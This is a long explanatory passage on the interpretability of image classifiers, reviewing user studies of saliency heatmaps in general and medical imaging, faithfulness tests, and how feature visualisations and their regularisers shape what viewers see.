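The researchers also tried integrated gradients in a pilot study but dropped it because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The table gives each group's average accuracy in percent.

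| Extra information | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three training photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Two-thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, because the researchers had deliberately included many mistakes and altered photographs. When they left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match an ordinary set, heatmaps did much better on ImageNet. A simple rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.79 percent of the time. People with the confidence score alone reached 84.79 percent, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77 percent, one of the best results for heatmaps in any of these experiments.

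Users of the prominent-object map, which contains no information about the classifier, also beat the simple rule by roughly 6 to 8 points, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly in the mixed test. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from directing people's attention to the right object rather than from showing how the classifier works. That is useful, but it could mislead people about why the network succeeded or failed.

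Dogs were harder because most people don't know many breeds. People shown a confidence score or a heatmap did worse than the simple rule, which was right 81.14 percent of the time on the ordinary mix of photographs. People shown three training photographs did slightly better than the rule, at 82.88 percent. The heatmaps usually covered a large part of the dog without picking out a feature that distinguishes breeds.

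Expertise in machine learning didn't obviously make Grad-CAM more useful. Five researchers who used it on ImageNet averaged 68.00 percent, while six who used training photographs averaged 76.67 percent. The groups were very small, and no experts worked without an explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps that matched the object better helped people more. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between a map's overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object and people's accuracy was only 0.22, and it was even weaker for the other combinations of map type and photo set. In *HIVE*, overlap had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the network's answer. Overlap scores, which researchers often use to rank saliency methods, are therefore poor predictors of whether a map will help its users.

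### Finding a faulty network

Developers often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts in a network, such as recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a classifier with this fault. Participants trusted it less after seeing maps that highlighted the snow. The heatmaps moved trust in the right direction here, although the fault was simple and obvious.

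In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried a wider range of faults. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Each person saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's labels and a saliency map (plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients), then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the classifier.

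Participants gave low ratings to a network trained on some wrong labels and to one with a randomised final layer, but said they relied mainly on the labels the networks gave, which were visibly wrong. The maps mattered more for a network that had learned to use the background. Its median rating was 2 with plain gradients or SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a sound network, but with integrated gradients both networks had a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the maps weren't highlighting what they expected, yet some still recommended the network.

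The wolf demonstration and the quality test both used backgrounds that anyone can recognise once a map highlights them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody knows what to look for. They trained networks to rely on one of three artificial cues: a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In one medical example, every X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag, and the network used the tag to estimate bone age.

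The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the X-ray, but gave little sign of a problem with the network when the tag was absent. An explanation of a single image can't highlight a cue that isn't in that image. The blurred background was difficult to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

Maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it. Guided backpropagation was the best of four methods at highlighting a tag that the network used, but on the bone X-rays it was also the worst for these false alarms. This is to be expected from a method that partly copies the image, because a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

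Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers. They warned one of two groups that there might be a misleading cue. People who saw only the network's predictions gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 out of 5, whether or not they had been warned. SmoothGrad lowered the median to 3 in both groups, which is an improvement but not a clear rejection. The only clear rejection, a median of 2, came from people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's output depends on a concept chosen by the user.

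The 2022 results support a fairly narrow use of heatmaps. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a visible cue should collect images that contain it, draw maps for the label it might favour and check whether they highlight the cue. Because the maps can give false alarms, the developer should then remove the cue and check whether the output changes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

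### Grading retinal photographs

Doctors differ from most participants in these experiments because they can judge the image without the network. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a heatmap adds to that judgement. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. They worked without help, with the network's grade alone, or with its grade and an integrated gradients heatmap. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the heatmap from that of the grade.

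Nearly all the gain in detection came from the network's grade. Ophthalmology 360, a trade publication, reports that doctors detected 79 percent of cases of moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy on their own, 88 percent with the grade, and 89 percent with both the grade and the heatmap. In most cases the heatmap made no difference. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* describes one eye with sight-threatening disease that two of three unaided doctors missed. All three doctors who saw the network's grades without a heatmap caught it.

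Seeing the grade and heatmap together improved doctors' accuracy on diseased eyes but reduced it on healthy ones. The doctors still rarely mistook a healthy eye for one with moderate disease. Both results can be true because grading a healthy eye as mildly diseased is an error that doesn't cross the threshold for moderate disease. Accuracy on healthy eyes may have fallen because a heatmap can highlight something even in a healthy eye, which may encourage a doctor to see harmless variation as an early lesion. This drop matters for screening services because most of their patients may not have the disease.

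Both kinds of help made the doctors more confident but slower, although the heatmap group sped up most with practice. In Modern Retina (2019), Rahimy, one of the researchers, said that general ophthalmologists did worse than the network on their own and matched it with help, while retina specialists matched it on their own and did better than it with help. The specialists also did better than the network when they saw the grade without a heatmap.

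### Where the disease is on a chest X-ray

Doctors may look for disease in the bright area of a chest X-ray heatmap. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this would work. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, as a reference. The researchers then compared this reference with outlines from seven saliency methods and from a separate group of radiologists.

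They used two scores. The first was the overlap between two outlines, calculated as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The second was the hit rate, which is how often the brightest pixel, or the single point a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline. A map can do well on one score and badly on the other. For one patch of fluid, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest pixel was still inside the reference outline.

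Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but the radiologists were better. Across the ten findings, its overlap averaged 26.6 percent lower than theirs and its hit rate 29.4 percent lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2 percent lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places, as might be expected of a method that draws its map from a coarse grid.

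Grad-CAM did have significantly better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, its overlap was 56.1 percent higher. This difference may be due as much to the radiologists as to Grad-CAM, since radiologists can disagree about where such a region ends. By hit rate, Grad-CAM was not significantly better on any finding.

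The comparison included only X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding, which favoured Grad-CAM. The radiologists also had an advantage, because they knew which findings were present before they drew their outlines.

The results for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers show why doctors shouldn't rely on a heatmap to locate a finding, even when the classifier is good. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the network scored the one with the device higher 96.9 percent of the time. Yet the brightest pixel in its Grad-CAM map was on the device in only 35.7 percent of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the network or the saliency method could be responsible for the misses.

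Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that the team concluded saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. That seems right for locating disease, but the study did not test whether Grad-CAM makes doctors read X-rays better or worse. Developers still use the study's outlines to test new designs, including *MedicalPatchNet*, a classifier that examines an X-ray patch by patch.

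### Testing whether a map is faithful

Overlap with a radiologist's outline measures only whether a map is plausible. Deletion tests are a common way to test faithfulness. They remove the highest-scoring parts of an image first and plot the network's confidence against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve. If confidence falls in a straight line from 0.8 to zero as the whole image is removed, the area is 0.4. If it falls in a straight line from 0.8 to zero by the time half the image is removed, the area is 0.2. A lower score means that the map ranks the important parts higher.

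As in the comparison of reference images, the result can depend on what the software puts in place of the missing parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) demonstrated this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* with a network that divides breast MRI scans into patches and classifies each scan as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They replaced patches with extreme black or white values, or with the darkest value in the scan. They also used attention masking, which leaves the scan unchanged but stops the network from using the chosen patches.

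These are some of the deletion scores for two of the methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Order of removal | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was hardly better than removing patches at random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random. The likely reason is that the black patches were darker than anything in the test scans. Because the network had not been trained on anything like them, its confidence fell wherever they were placed, so the test mostly measured the effect of unfamiliar images. A developer who used only black patches might wrongly conclude that none of the maps were informative.

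Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changes with the test. This claim is less convincing for the two leading methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. When their maps explained a particular diagnosis, their deletion scores were never more than 0.01 apart and had overlapping error ranges, whatever replaced the patches. The middle of the ranking is also uncertain, because the paper gives GMAR a deletion score of 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another, apparently for the same test. The difference between black patches and attention masking is much larger than either of these gaps.

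A map's score also depends on whether it explains a single label. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three diagnoses, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random removal. Comparing Grad-CAM with a method that produces the same map for all labels would therefore be unfair unless the test accounts for this.

The study is limited because it used one network, which was right on only 57 percent of the test scans, and involved no doctors. But on one malignant scan, every map made for that diagnosis highlighted the lesion, including maps from methods that did poorly in the deletion tests. A radiologist who judged the maps by whether they highlighted the lesion could not have told which methods were more faithful.

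## How a feature visualisation is made, and how much of it comes from the regulariser

A program generates every pixel of a feature visualisation, so there is no original image to check it against, unlike a heatmap, which a doctor can compare with the scan underneath. A regulariser has also influenced almost every published example, so the viewer sees its effects mixed with those of the unit.

### Climbing the gradient

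Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, devised the basic method, which they called activation maximisation. It leaves the weights of a trained network alone and adjusts the image instead:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on it and record the unit's activation.
3. Use backpropagation to find the slope of the activation for every pixel.
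4. Move each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising by much.

If $a(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation on image $\mathbf{x}$ and $\eta$ is a small step size, each round makes the change

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(\mathbf{x})}{\partial \mathbf{x}}$$

The program could excite many units just by making the pixel values larger. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after each step so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the average norm of the training images.

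Finding the image that most activates a first-layer unit doesn't require gradient ascent. The unit's input is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the image of a given norm that maximises it is proportional to the weights. With two pixels, weights of 3 and 4 and a norm of 1, the best image has values of 0.6 and 0.8, which give an activation of 5. This image satisfies Tufte's proportionality principle exactly because its pixel values are proportional to the weights, which anyone can check against the table of weights.

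Deeper units have no such table. Erhan and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits or tiny patches of photographs, then ran the program on units in the third layer from nine random starting images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and a similar activation. They concluded that this one pattern characterises a unit well.

### Why the image fills with noise

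On the much larger networks that classify photographs, the plain method produces images that resemble television static. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, is the best-known guide to the problem. In their experiments on GoogLeNet, the images filled with high-frequency noise, meaning that brightness and colour changed sharply from one pixel to the next. If the program ran long enough, some of what the unit detects usually also appeared, but the noise dominated.

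Researchers don't fully understand why checkerboard patterns appear in feature visualisations, but part of the cause seems to be layers that move across the image more than one pixel at a time. Suppose a layer applies its weights to three neighbouring pixels, then moves along by two pixels and applies them again. Every second pixel falls inside two of these groups of three, while its neighbours fall inside only one. If everything else is equal, the shared pixels have twice the gradient of their neighbours. Each optimisation step then adds faint stripes along one dimension, or a checkerboard across two, whatever the unit detects.

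The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered imperceptibly so that a network mislabels them, like the panda that VGG-16 called a busby. Networks respond strongly to some faint patterns that ordinary photographs don't contain, and a program that can choose any image will find them.

### What each remedy adds

One remedy is to change what the program maximises. It subtracts a penalty $R$ from the activation, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses:

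$$a(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda R(\mathbf{x})$$

A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore discourages stripes more than a single edge, but it also discourages the edge, which may be what the unit detects. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback.

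Before each step, the program randomly shifts (jitters), rotates and rescales the image a little, so a pattern has to excite the unit in many slightly different positions. Moving the row 0, 1, 0, 1 along by one pixel swaps its light and dark pixels, so stripes that depend on exact alignment lose their effect, while a dog's snout stays recognisable after the same move. For most of their images, Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps, each with a jitter of up to 16 pixels, a rescaling of up to 5 percent, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second jitter of up to 8 pixels.

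Olah and colleagues also used a Fourier parameterisation, which describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradual ones to fine ripples. The program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that the fine ripples change more slowly. Every image is still possible and excites the unit as much as before, but the search may end at a different image. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser, though it did seem to reduce noise when they turned the regularisers off.

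The strongest remedy is a learned prior, usually a second network trained to generate realistic images. The program searches only among images that this generator can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues concede that it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the network under study and which came from the prior.

### From DeepDream to current methods

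Researchers have judged these remedies largely by how readable the pictures are. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, for instance, introduced several new regularisers because earlier versions of the idea produced less recognisable images.

In the same year, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka's *Inceptionism* (2015) popularised the technique now known as DeepDream. It usually starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer detects, so a cloud that slightly resembles a bird gradually turns into one. They also grew a picture of a banana from noise, but reported that this didn't work very well until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Later in the post they described landscapes grown from noise as "purely the result of the neural network", although they had made a design choice there too,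 by zooming in on the image between rounds.

The 2017 recipe struggled on newer and deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed a replacement called MACO. It fixes the strength of every wave at its average in natural images and lets the program change only the waves' positions, which matter more than their strengths when people recognise objects. This removes the need to choose $\lambda$, but fixing the strengths is still a constraint. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network relies on may require images with wave strengths unlike those of natural photographs.

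Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, adjust an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference photographs, rather than maximising the activation. Among the networks they tested, ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4 percent of MACO's and 21.3 percent of those made with the older Fourier method. MACO and the Fourier method explicitly raise the score for the intended class, but Görgün and colleagues think the resulting pictures contain irrelevant features that mislead the network.

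VITAL's pictures were also easier for people to name in a study with 58 participants. However, the reference photographs for a class are a random selection from that class, so anything that often appears in them can get into the picture, whether or not the network relies on it. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit. They get the weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method, so the picture also depends on how faithful that method is.

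### Erasing the regulariser

Removing the regulariser from a feature visualisation raises the activation but makes the picture unreadable. This differs from applying Tufte's data-ink test to a scatterplot, where a heavy grid can be erased without losing any points.

Fel and colleagues measured this on FlexiViT, a classifier that processes images as patches. They removed the random changes each method applies during the climb (crops and noise for MACO; jitter, rotation and others for the Fourier method). The table's last column is a standard measure of how far the pictures are from real photographs of the same classes, and lower is better.

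| Method | Score for the class | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| MACO without crops, noise or its transparency mask | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier method, complete | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier method without random changes | 12.4 | 312.5 |

The Fourier method's class score nearly quadrupled without the random changes. A caption such as "the image that most excites this unit" would therefore be false for the readable version, which was made with those changes.

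A regulariser is also hard to separate from the unit afterwards. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximising $a - \lambda R$ is the same as finding the most probable image when probability is proportional to

$$e^{a(\mathbf{x})}\,e^{-\lambda R(\mathbf{x})}$$

The regulariser acts as an assumption about which images are likely, even if the researcher thought of it only as a way to reduce noise. Its penalty is subtracted from the activation, so an image with an activation of 10 and a penalty of 4 gets the same score as one with an activation of 7 and a penalty of 1. Someone who sees only the final image can't tell how much of it comes from the activation and how much from the regulariser.

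Their own method uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image over many steps, and nudges each step towards a higher activation. They compared it with MACO on 100 directions in the vision network DINOv3, after adjusting the methods to reach similar activations (an average of 16.20 for the diffusion method and 16.51 for MACO). Four people rated the clarity of the pictures from 1 to 4, and gave the diffusion method an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92. With activations this close, the difference in clarity must come mainly from the prior and the way each method searches.

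In another test, Zhou and colleagues added a second goal, matching a fixed text prompt. Across four images, they raised the prompt-matching score from about 4 to 41. The content of the pictures changed greatly, while the unit's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different pictures can therefore produce similarly high activations, and the choice of prior strongly affects which one the viewer sees. Zhou and colleagues accept that a preference for natural images may also hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

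Sometimes the regulariser's contribution is obvious. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes synthetic images made with a penalty on pixel values "to promote dark backgrounds". A dark background is therefore design variation in Tufte's sense, and a viewer who didn't know about the penalty could mistake it for something the network responds to.

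### Whether the noise is the data

If a network uses the patterns in this noise to classify photographs, a regulariser that removes them is removing data.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the best case for this view. They took a set of training photographs, picked a random label for each and altered the photograph imperceptibly until a trained network gave it that label. Then they relabelled the photograph to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten labels, where guessing would get 10 percent. The same experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet gave 87.9 percent. The new network could have learned this only from the alterations, so they must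 contain patterns that also help to classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that priors chosen to make explanations readable hide features the network uses.

Others doubt that this covers all the noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether such patterns are useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, the noise would be hard to separate from the readable picture.

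*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alterations that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Bugs generally don't fool copies of the network trained from different random starting weights, and they are fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 86 percent of the altered pictures designed not to fool other copies went back to their original label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95 percent of the time.

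This is a better reason to use random jitter and rotation than the look of the resulting images. They should remove many of the patterns specific to one set of weights while keeping those that recur across copies of the network, whereas a smoothness penalty removes fine detail of both kinds. The evidence is indirect, because Crawford and colleagues altered small photographs instead of generating images from noise, and their networks had been trained with the same random changes.

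Superposition may also explain the noise. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 labels from only 512 numbers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial changes look like noise because they push many unrelated features that overlap with the target. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data. If this is right, the noise correctly reflects the network's arithmetic but is a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

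Changing the network can make the regulariser unnecessary. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used networks trained on images altered to cause as many errors as possible. Activation maximisation on these networks produced recognisable patterns without a regulariser. For a given unit, different starting images led to the same concept, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. On a standard network, the same procedure often returned something close to the starting image.

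These pictures pass the data-ink test because there is no regulariser to erase. Engstrom and colleagues describe the special training as itself a prior, but this prior is part of the network that produces the answers. However, a picture from a specially trained network isn't evidence about the standard network that a company may be using.

### One extreme out of context

Even without a regulariser, showing a single optimised image would break Tufte's rule against quoting data out of context, because readers can infer little from it about how the unit responds to other images. Photographs from a data set can show what activates the unit weakly, moderately and strongly.

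Unit 143 in GoogleNet's layer mixed4a shows how one visualisation can mislead. The single optimised image has eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues generated several images at once, with a reward for differing from one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

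The reward is called a diversity term. For each image, the software makes a table $G$ of how strongly every pair of channels is active in the same places. If $A^i_{xy}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $x,y$, the table and the diversity term $C$ are

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A^i_{xy}A^j_{xy}, \qquad C = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \ne p}\frac{G_p \cdot G_q}{\lVert G_p\rVert\,\lVert G_q\rVert}$$

where $p$ and $q$ run over the images and the software treats each table as one long list. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, so four identical images would score −12, one for each ordered pair. The program raises this towards zero by making the images differ.

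For unit 55 in layer mixed4e, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars. No single description covers all three, and a picture of a cat alone would be a correct example but give a false impression of the unit. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single neurons may not be the right parts of a network to interpret.

Optimising a set of images to differ from one another can add unrelated details, including eyes, and may separate the images in unnatural ways. A sensible display would put several optimised images beside photographs from across the unit's activation range, with the activation printed under each.

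Viewers could also use the activations to tell when a picture comes mostly from the prior. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualisation to directions inside an image generator that works over a series of time steps. One direction gave clear human figures at two time steps, where the strongest activations were 6.7 and 3.4. At a third time step, the activation reached only 1.8, and the images were plain and resembled the prior.

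### Causes and correlates

Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation has an advantage over photographs because it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of fur usually contain eyes too, because animals have both. A program that starts from noise should produce eyes only if they raise the activation.

This is a good argument for the plain method, where every change to the image follows the gradient. It gets weaker as the regulariser gets stronger, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge in their own comparison of methods. A generator trained on photographs may add a face to a patch of fur because the two appear together in its training data. The causal claim is therefore most secure for the images that people find hardest to interpret. Unit 143 is also an awkward example, since its first optimised image had eyes, which turned out not to be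 necessary to activate the unit. Experiments are needed to test whether viewers can use these pictures to predict causes.

A detail in a visualisation is stronger evidence about the network when the regulariser is unlikely to have produced it. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures of dumbbells, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A rule that neighbouring pixels should be similar can produce smooth patches but is very unlikely to produce an arm, so the arms probably reflect something the network learned. They would be much weaker evidence if a generator trained on photographs had drawn them. A direct check would be to compare the network's scores for photographs of dumbbells with and without an arm.

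## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its picture?

If a feature visualisation shows what a unit detects, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. In experiments, these synthetic images did help people predict extreme responses, but real photographs that excite the same unit usually helped more. Neither kind of image helped people much to identify which part of a photograph causes the response.

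### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of this kind on units inside a network. Participants saw two photographs, one that excites a channel of GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1) very strongly and one that excites it very weakly, and picked the one they thought excited it more. To guide their choice, they had nine reference images that strongly excite the channel and nine that barely excite it. The references were either synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, or photographs from ImageNet.

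The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent with photographs. Without references, they were right close to 50 percent of the time, which is chance. With photographs, they were also more confident, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images.

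Borowski and colleagues argue that natural images are the right test because people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on them. That seems fair, even if matching photographs with photographs is easier. The 82 percent accuracy is still well above chance.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly exciting image, participants scored 65 percent if it was synthetic and 73 percent if it was a photograph. With the full set of 18, they scored 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. That synthetic score was ten points lower than in the first experiment, while the photograph score was almost the same, so the 82 percent measured there for synthetic images may be too high. The 65 percent figure is probably the most relevant for someone reading a paper that prints one synthetic image per unit.

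Experts did no better than lay people. Units that Olah and colleagues had selected as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant. A modest effect could go undetected in groups this small, but there was no sign that the published examples were very unrepresentative.

Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting. The researchers were often surprised that participants had answered correctly, and couldn't tell how they had done it.

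### Covering part of a photograph

People can choose the right photograph for the wrong reason. Suppose a unit responds to fur, but someone looks at its reference images and decides that it detects dogs' faces. They will still pick a photograph of a dog over one of a bridge.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that detects this mistake. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more.

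This is a fairer test of whether people understand the mechanism, because they have to predict the effect of an intervention. Both copies show the same scene, so a general resemblance to the references is little help. If one square covers the dog's face and the other covers its back, someone who thinks the unit responds to faces will give a different answer from someone who thinks it responds to fur. The task therefore tests the causal advantage that Olah and colleagues had claimed for feature visualisation.

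The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and two experts, the paper's first two authors. For reference, each crowdworker saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, or nothing. The table compares the results with those of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

| References | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
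|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 82% | about 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

The groups shown the mixture and the blurred photographs also scored 66 to 67 percent. Every group given reference images did significantly better than the group given none, but synthetic images had no significant advantage over the alternatives.

The bottom row shows how well people can guess without any information about the unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures an explanation's utility by how much it raises people's chance of predicting the network correctly. By this measure, synthetic images have a utility of about 0.32 in the first task and only 0.08 in the second. Even 0.08 may overstate their utility. Always choosing the copy whose main object is uncovered scored 63 percent without using any information about the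 unit, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the two experts did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers. The choice of unit mattered more. People did well on one unit that apparently responded to yellow and black, but barely beat chance on many others. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a square of fixed size may not fit over whatever the unit responds to, which limits the test's precision.

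Better synthetic images may help somewhat. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the task with 174 people, in which images made with MACO led to significantly more correct answers than images made with the 2017 recipe. The units came from the network's output layer, where each stands for a label such as "greyhound". It's unclear whether the improvement would carry over to units in the middle of a network, which often don't correspond to anything with a name.

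### Newer networks and weaker responses

The early experiments all used GoogLeNet, and units in newer networks might be easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

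None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent on all of them, and synthetic images helped less for every network. Some of that gap may exist because researchers had tuned the method for making synthetic images mainly on GoogLeNet. For a fairer comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues automatically adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network.

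One network was trained in the way Engstrom and colleagues used to get recognisable images without a regulariser. Its synthetic images were substantially more helpful than those of an ordinary network with the same design, which supports their approach, but photographs were still far better.

The most worrying result for feature visualisation came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the test photographs slightly less extreme. The original photographs were those that excited the unit most and least in the whole collection. The replacements, used for two networks, came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with synthetic images.

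A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit very strongly compared with most photographs. In a collection the size of ImageNet's training set (1.28 million images), only about 13,000 would activate it more. People may therefore learn something from a synthetic image about the top few photographs, but almost nothing about the rest.

The change would make the test unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and something else just below. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This suggests the test is reasonable but doesn't prove it, because a unit that responds to several things could also produce a smooth curve.

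### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet with human participants would cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to estimate how similar two images look to people.

Call the strongly and weakly exciting references $E^+$ and $E^-$, and the two test photographs $q^+$ and $q^-$. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity of a photograph to a set of references, the estimated chance of a correct answer is

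$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small sample of human scores. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.4. The bracket is then 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is positive, so the program favours the right answer. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such trials.

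Across units, the program's scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The program also predicted which untested units a new group of 236 people would find easy or hard.

DreamSim reproduces the pattern of human scores by comparing only how images look, with no information about how the network works. The task may therefore mainly measure whether the photographs that excite a unit look alike. Even a network with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. People could predict those responses without understanding anything the network had learned.

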